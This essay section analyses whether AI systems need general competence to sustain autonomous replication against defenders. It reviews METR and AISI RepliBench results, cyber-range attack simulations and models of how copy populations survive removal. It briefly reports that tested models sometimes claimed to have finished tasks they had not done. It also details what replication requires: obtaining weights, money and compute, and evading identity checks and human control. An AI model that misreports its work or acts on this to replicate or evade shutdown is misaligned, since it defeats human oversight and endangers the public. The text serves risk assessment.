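People can also help without directing anything. An AI system might pay a stranger to collect a parcel or fill in a form without explaining why. Tomašev and colleagues say that whether a group of agents and people counts as a patchwork AGI depends on how much of the work the people do and how much control they have. They would still count it as one "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work while people do only narrow tasks. The defender's answer fails here because a person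 supplies the missing skill while the AI remains in charge.

Testing models one at a time could therefore miss a dangerous arrangement. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), which analyses how groups of agents come to divide up work, concludes that better routing or communication alone can make a whole group coordinate. Tests of individual agents would not detect this coordination, because no individual agent has to change. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring whether a network of agents regularly solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, and in how many fields.

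## Is general competence needed when an operation must last and opponents respond?

An attacker who doesn't care which victim it hits can move on after a failure, and a narrow program can get past some obstacles with a person's help. These workarounds are less dependable when a system has to run by itself for months while people try to shut it down. Of the four test cases, this last one looks like the strongest support for the argument that unforeseen obstacles require general competence.

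### What replication and adaptation require

The usual name for the ability in question is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a METR study, say that an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- earn money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
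- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its scaffold and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

They don't assume the system has to escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal the weights. They worry about what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years. Even simple crimes such as blackmail could cause great harm on that scale.

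The fourth ability makes part of the argument true by definition. A program that can't abandon a failing strategy isn't fully capable of ARA, however many copies it makes. The Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines without this ability. So we have to ask whether a harmful operation can last without ARA, as well as whether ARA requires general competence.

The researchers who developed the idea in 2023 used "adaptation" to mean coping with fairly ordinary changes. A website the agent uses might close, a bank might change its identity checks, an email provider might tighten its spam filter, or a competitor might undercut the agent's prices. They didn't expect an agent to survive a transformation of the whole internet, such as a rule that everyone must prove they are human before going online. They also asked only for a plausible case that the agent could withstand attempts to shut it down, since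 nobody can safely test this in the real world.

They sorted test tasks by how much a failure would reveal. Nearly any agent capable of ARA should be able to open an email account or install a small language model, so failing at such tasks is strong evidence that an agent is not capable of ARA. Other tasks are borderline. Completing a large web-design job for a client would be a good way to earn money, but an agent that couldn't do it might find another. An agent could likewise lack any one of the other borderline skills and still succeed.

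This fits Carlsmith's view that a dangerous system can lack most skills. An agent that can't design websites may be able to sell translations instead, but one that can't earn, steal or borrow anything can't pay for its computers. A lasting operation of this kind therefore needs at least one working method for each requirement, and a way to replace any method that stops working.

### From METR's first test to RepliBench

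Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. They gave each agent 12 tasks they believed were easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, all on four simple tasks: finding a password in a file system, placing a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

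Most of the failures were ordinary mistakes. One agent ended up repeating the same actions in more than half of the tasks it failed to complete. Agents also misdiagnosed errors, for example by deciding that their login details were invalid when the real problem was a mistake in the code. Another agent, asked to make sure that its own software would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut that software down. As in METR's later tests, broad skills were not enough to recover from setbacks, but the results don't show that a specialised system would have done worse.

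Kinniment and colleagues warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. METR later turned to broader measurements. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists aims that include finding better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control, and better understanding how test scores relate to real-world performance.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a more detailed test of replication called *RepliBench*. Its 20 evaluations contain 65 tasks and cover four capabilities an agent needs: obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new computers, getting the money or computing power to run copies, and keeping its access to those computers while avoiding human control.

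AISI tested seven models. They did well on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as renting suitable machines from a cloud provider or making a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the test of fooling a simple identity check of the kind banks use. The models also struggled to get model weights past realistic security measures and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

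The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. An agent had ten attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 50% would require only a 7% chance per attempt. Nine failures may not matter to an agent that can practise in private, but an agent that alerts a bank or a security team with its first attempt may not get a second.

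In other ways, the scores may understate what the models could do. Some models claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, stopped early, or refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. AISI also expected better image generation to make the identity check easier for later models.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI's report that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though no model in AISI's evaluations had tried to replicate spontaneously. The paper argues that people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents on purpose, and these agents wouldn't need any inclination of their own to replicate.

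### Do the parts add up to a working chain?

AISI tests the components of replication separately. It concludes that a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate by itself, but that a model that can do them all may still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

One reason is that small chances of failure multiply, as in the office example. If an operation has 20 parts and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, it will complete all of them only about 12% of the time. But if it can make three independent attempts at each part, its chance on each rises to 99.9%, and it will complete the whole operation 98% of the time. The agent's component scores are the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether it can recover from a failure.

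The parts of a real operation also affect one another. When tasks are tested separately, each starts from a clean state with whatever the agent needs. But during a real operation, a careless choice in the first week may get an account suspended in the third, when a new copy of the agent needs it. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents delegating work to copies of themselves often left out crucial information such as login details. This mistake wouldn't appear in a test where the researchers supply those details.

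An agent may also be able to replicate despite failing at one component. RepliBench treats obtaining the model's weights as necessary, whereas the METR study leaves it out because a person might supply them. An agent that can't pass a bank's identity check might use only cryptocurrency, or pay a person to open the account. AISI allows for this by saying that its conclusion holds under its own breakdown of what replication requires.

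In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed gave conflicting evidence. They counted one of the two, RepliBench, as weak evidence against the ability. Neither study showed an AI replicating over a long period without human help while dealing with a realistic series of obstacles. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so we can't infer much from it about the models of late 2026.

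The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in February. It found that for humans to lose control, AI systems would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world settings, and that systems at the time could not do this. Both assessments support the view that having the component skills is not enough, but they don't settle whether AI systems would also need general competence or only greater reliability.

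### Obstacles that opponents create

In an environment that stays the same, surprises become rarer as the system gains experience. But an opponent who sees what the system does can respond with something new, so the system's success can create its next obstacle. For example, if a company blocks an account and the system opens another in the same way, the company might start checking for that method.

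A regular disturbance is much easier to learn to handle than an opponent who responds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of self-replication in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's services to reclaim computing resources. An agent could learn to expect this and keep a spare copy running. That preparation would be little help against a human administrator who noticed the spare copies, because she might look for their source, change the passwords and warn other companies.

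The longer an operation runs, the more obstacles it meets, so its chance of success falls under the formula for a single path. Suppose that opponents create one new obstacle each week and that any unsolved obstacle ends the operation. A system that solves half of the obstacles has about a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting ten weeks. A system that solves nine in ten has a 0.4% chance of lasting a year, and one that solves 99 in 100 has a 59% chance. If opponents create an obstacle only once a month, the system that solves nine in ten has a 28% chance of lasting the year.

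These figures support the argument because a system that can't overcome new obstacles fails at the first one. But they also imply that a generally competent system may not last long.

A narrow system might last longer if its developer prepared alternatives in advance. With 50 versions that each took opponents a week to block, the program could last most of a year without working out anything new. But the versions would eventually run out, and opponents who found a feature common to all 50 could block them together. Pathogens, one of Carlsmith's examples, avoid this limit because random variation keeps producing new types, and those that evade the body's defences spread. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, so adaptation without understanding is harder to reproduce in software.

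Opponents can also learn from a failure that seems minor. If every copy of an agent pays its bills from the same account, investigating one copy may expose all of them. An agent therefore has to consider what its opponents can infer as well as whether its current task succeeds. This takes some understanding of people and institutions, so competence in a single technical domain probably would not be enough.

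### A 32-step attack without defenders

AISI's simulated network attacks test whether a model can sustain a long operation, although they last for hours or days rather than months. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

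A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model, including the earlier version, had solved it before.

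These results show that a general model can connect many steps without a person choosing each one. They also show how hard it is to complete a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model couldn't recover from a failure, a failure rate of just under 4% per step would result in only three completions in ten.

But the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and the model started with access to them. AISI lists three further differences from many real networks: nobody was trying to stop the attack, the networks lacked common defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. So a mistake that would have alerted defenders and might have ended a real operation only delayed the model. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

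In December, AISI published results from a harder simulation called Zero Energy. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier networks for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the new network had stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

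This is strong evidence that some general models can work out routes that nobody prepared for them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general model, so breadth alone doesn't explain the success. AISI reported no specialised attacker, so the comparison that premise 2 needs is still missing.

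Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The models also had one fixed goal, which GPT-6.2 Astra typically reached in about 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra in about 43. They didn't have to stay in the network afterwards or pay for their own computing.

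### When defenders respond

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could tighten security, look for intruders and respond during the attack. The attacker's score was the share of machines it took over, or the share of hidden markers ("flags") it collected from them.

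| Simulated network | No defender | AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test networks with 6 and 30 machines | All flags | No flags, with the most effective defence |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

Defenders made a very large difference, even though the attacker was a general language model. Static tests may therefore greatly overstate how well such a model would do against people or software that respond. But the attacker still took over several machines on the company network, so it would also be a mistake to understate what such a model can do against defenders.

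The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new obstacles. A defender that closes known weaknesses in the first few minutes may stop an attacker without reacting to it. Attacks on the test networks also ended after 60 minutes, so a defence that only delayed the attacker could count as a complete success. In an operation lasting months, the attacker could wait and try again, and the defender might make a mistake. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises of this kind, so independent replication would be valuable.

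Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a smaller, specialised model called alias2-mini in both roles. It attacked poorly even without opposition, collecting none of the flags on the test networks and one of 27 in another simulation. As a defender, it did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the test networks, where much of the work was tightening security in familiar ways.

On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. This fits the idea that a specialist can do well at routine work and fail when an opponent forces it to make judgements. But alias2-mini was also smaller than the model it was compared with, and replacing stolen passwords is a standard procedure rather than a novel obstacle.

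### When nobody responds

An operation that runs many copies of a program can survive failures that would end a single agent. Suppose each copy makes either two new copies or none before someone removes it. If 60% of copies make two, a population that starts with one copy has a one-in-three chance of never dying out, and a population that starts with ten has a 98% chance. If only 40% make two, every such population eventually dies out.

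Removing individual copies may therefore achieve little, while a measure that lowers every copy's chances from 60% to 40% ends the operation. The measure could be a software update, a new identity check or an agreement among cloud companies to refuse a certain kind of customer. Copies that could work out a way round it might bring their chances back above 50%, which copies of a fixed program could not do unless its author released a new version.

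But a fixed program's chances of lasting fall only if someone acts against it. The Mirai botnet, for example, still had about 100,000 infected devices half a year after it appeared. The owner of a camera that still works has little reason to check it for malicious software. A fixed program can in principle remain on neglected devices for years, because nobody creates the obstacle that would stop it.

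Fixed programs also need fewer resources to keep running. Mirai ran on other people's devices, so it didn't have to pay for hardware. A large AI model needs expensive hardware, so it has to earn, steal or borrow enough to keep running, which brings it into contact with banks, cloud companies and others who might notice it. Some of the obstacles that call for general competence therefore exist because generally competent systems need so much computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, which would make it much harder to contain.
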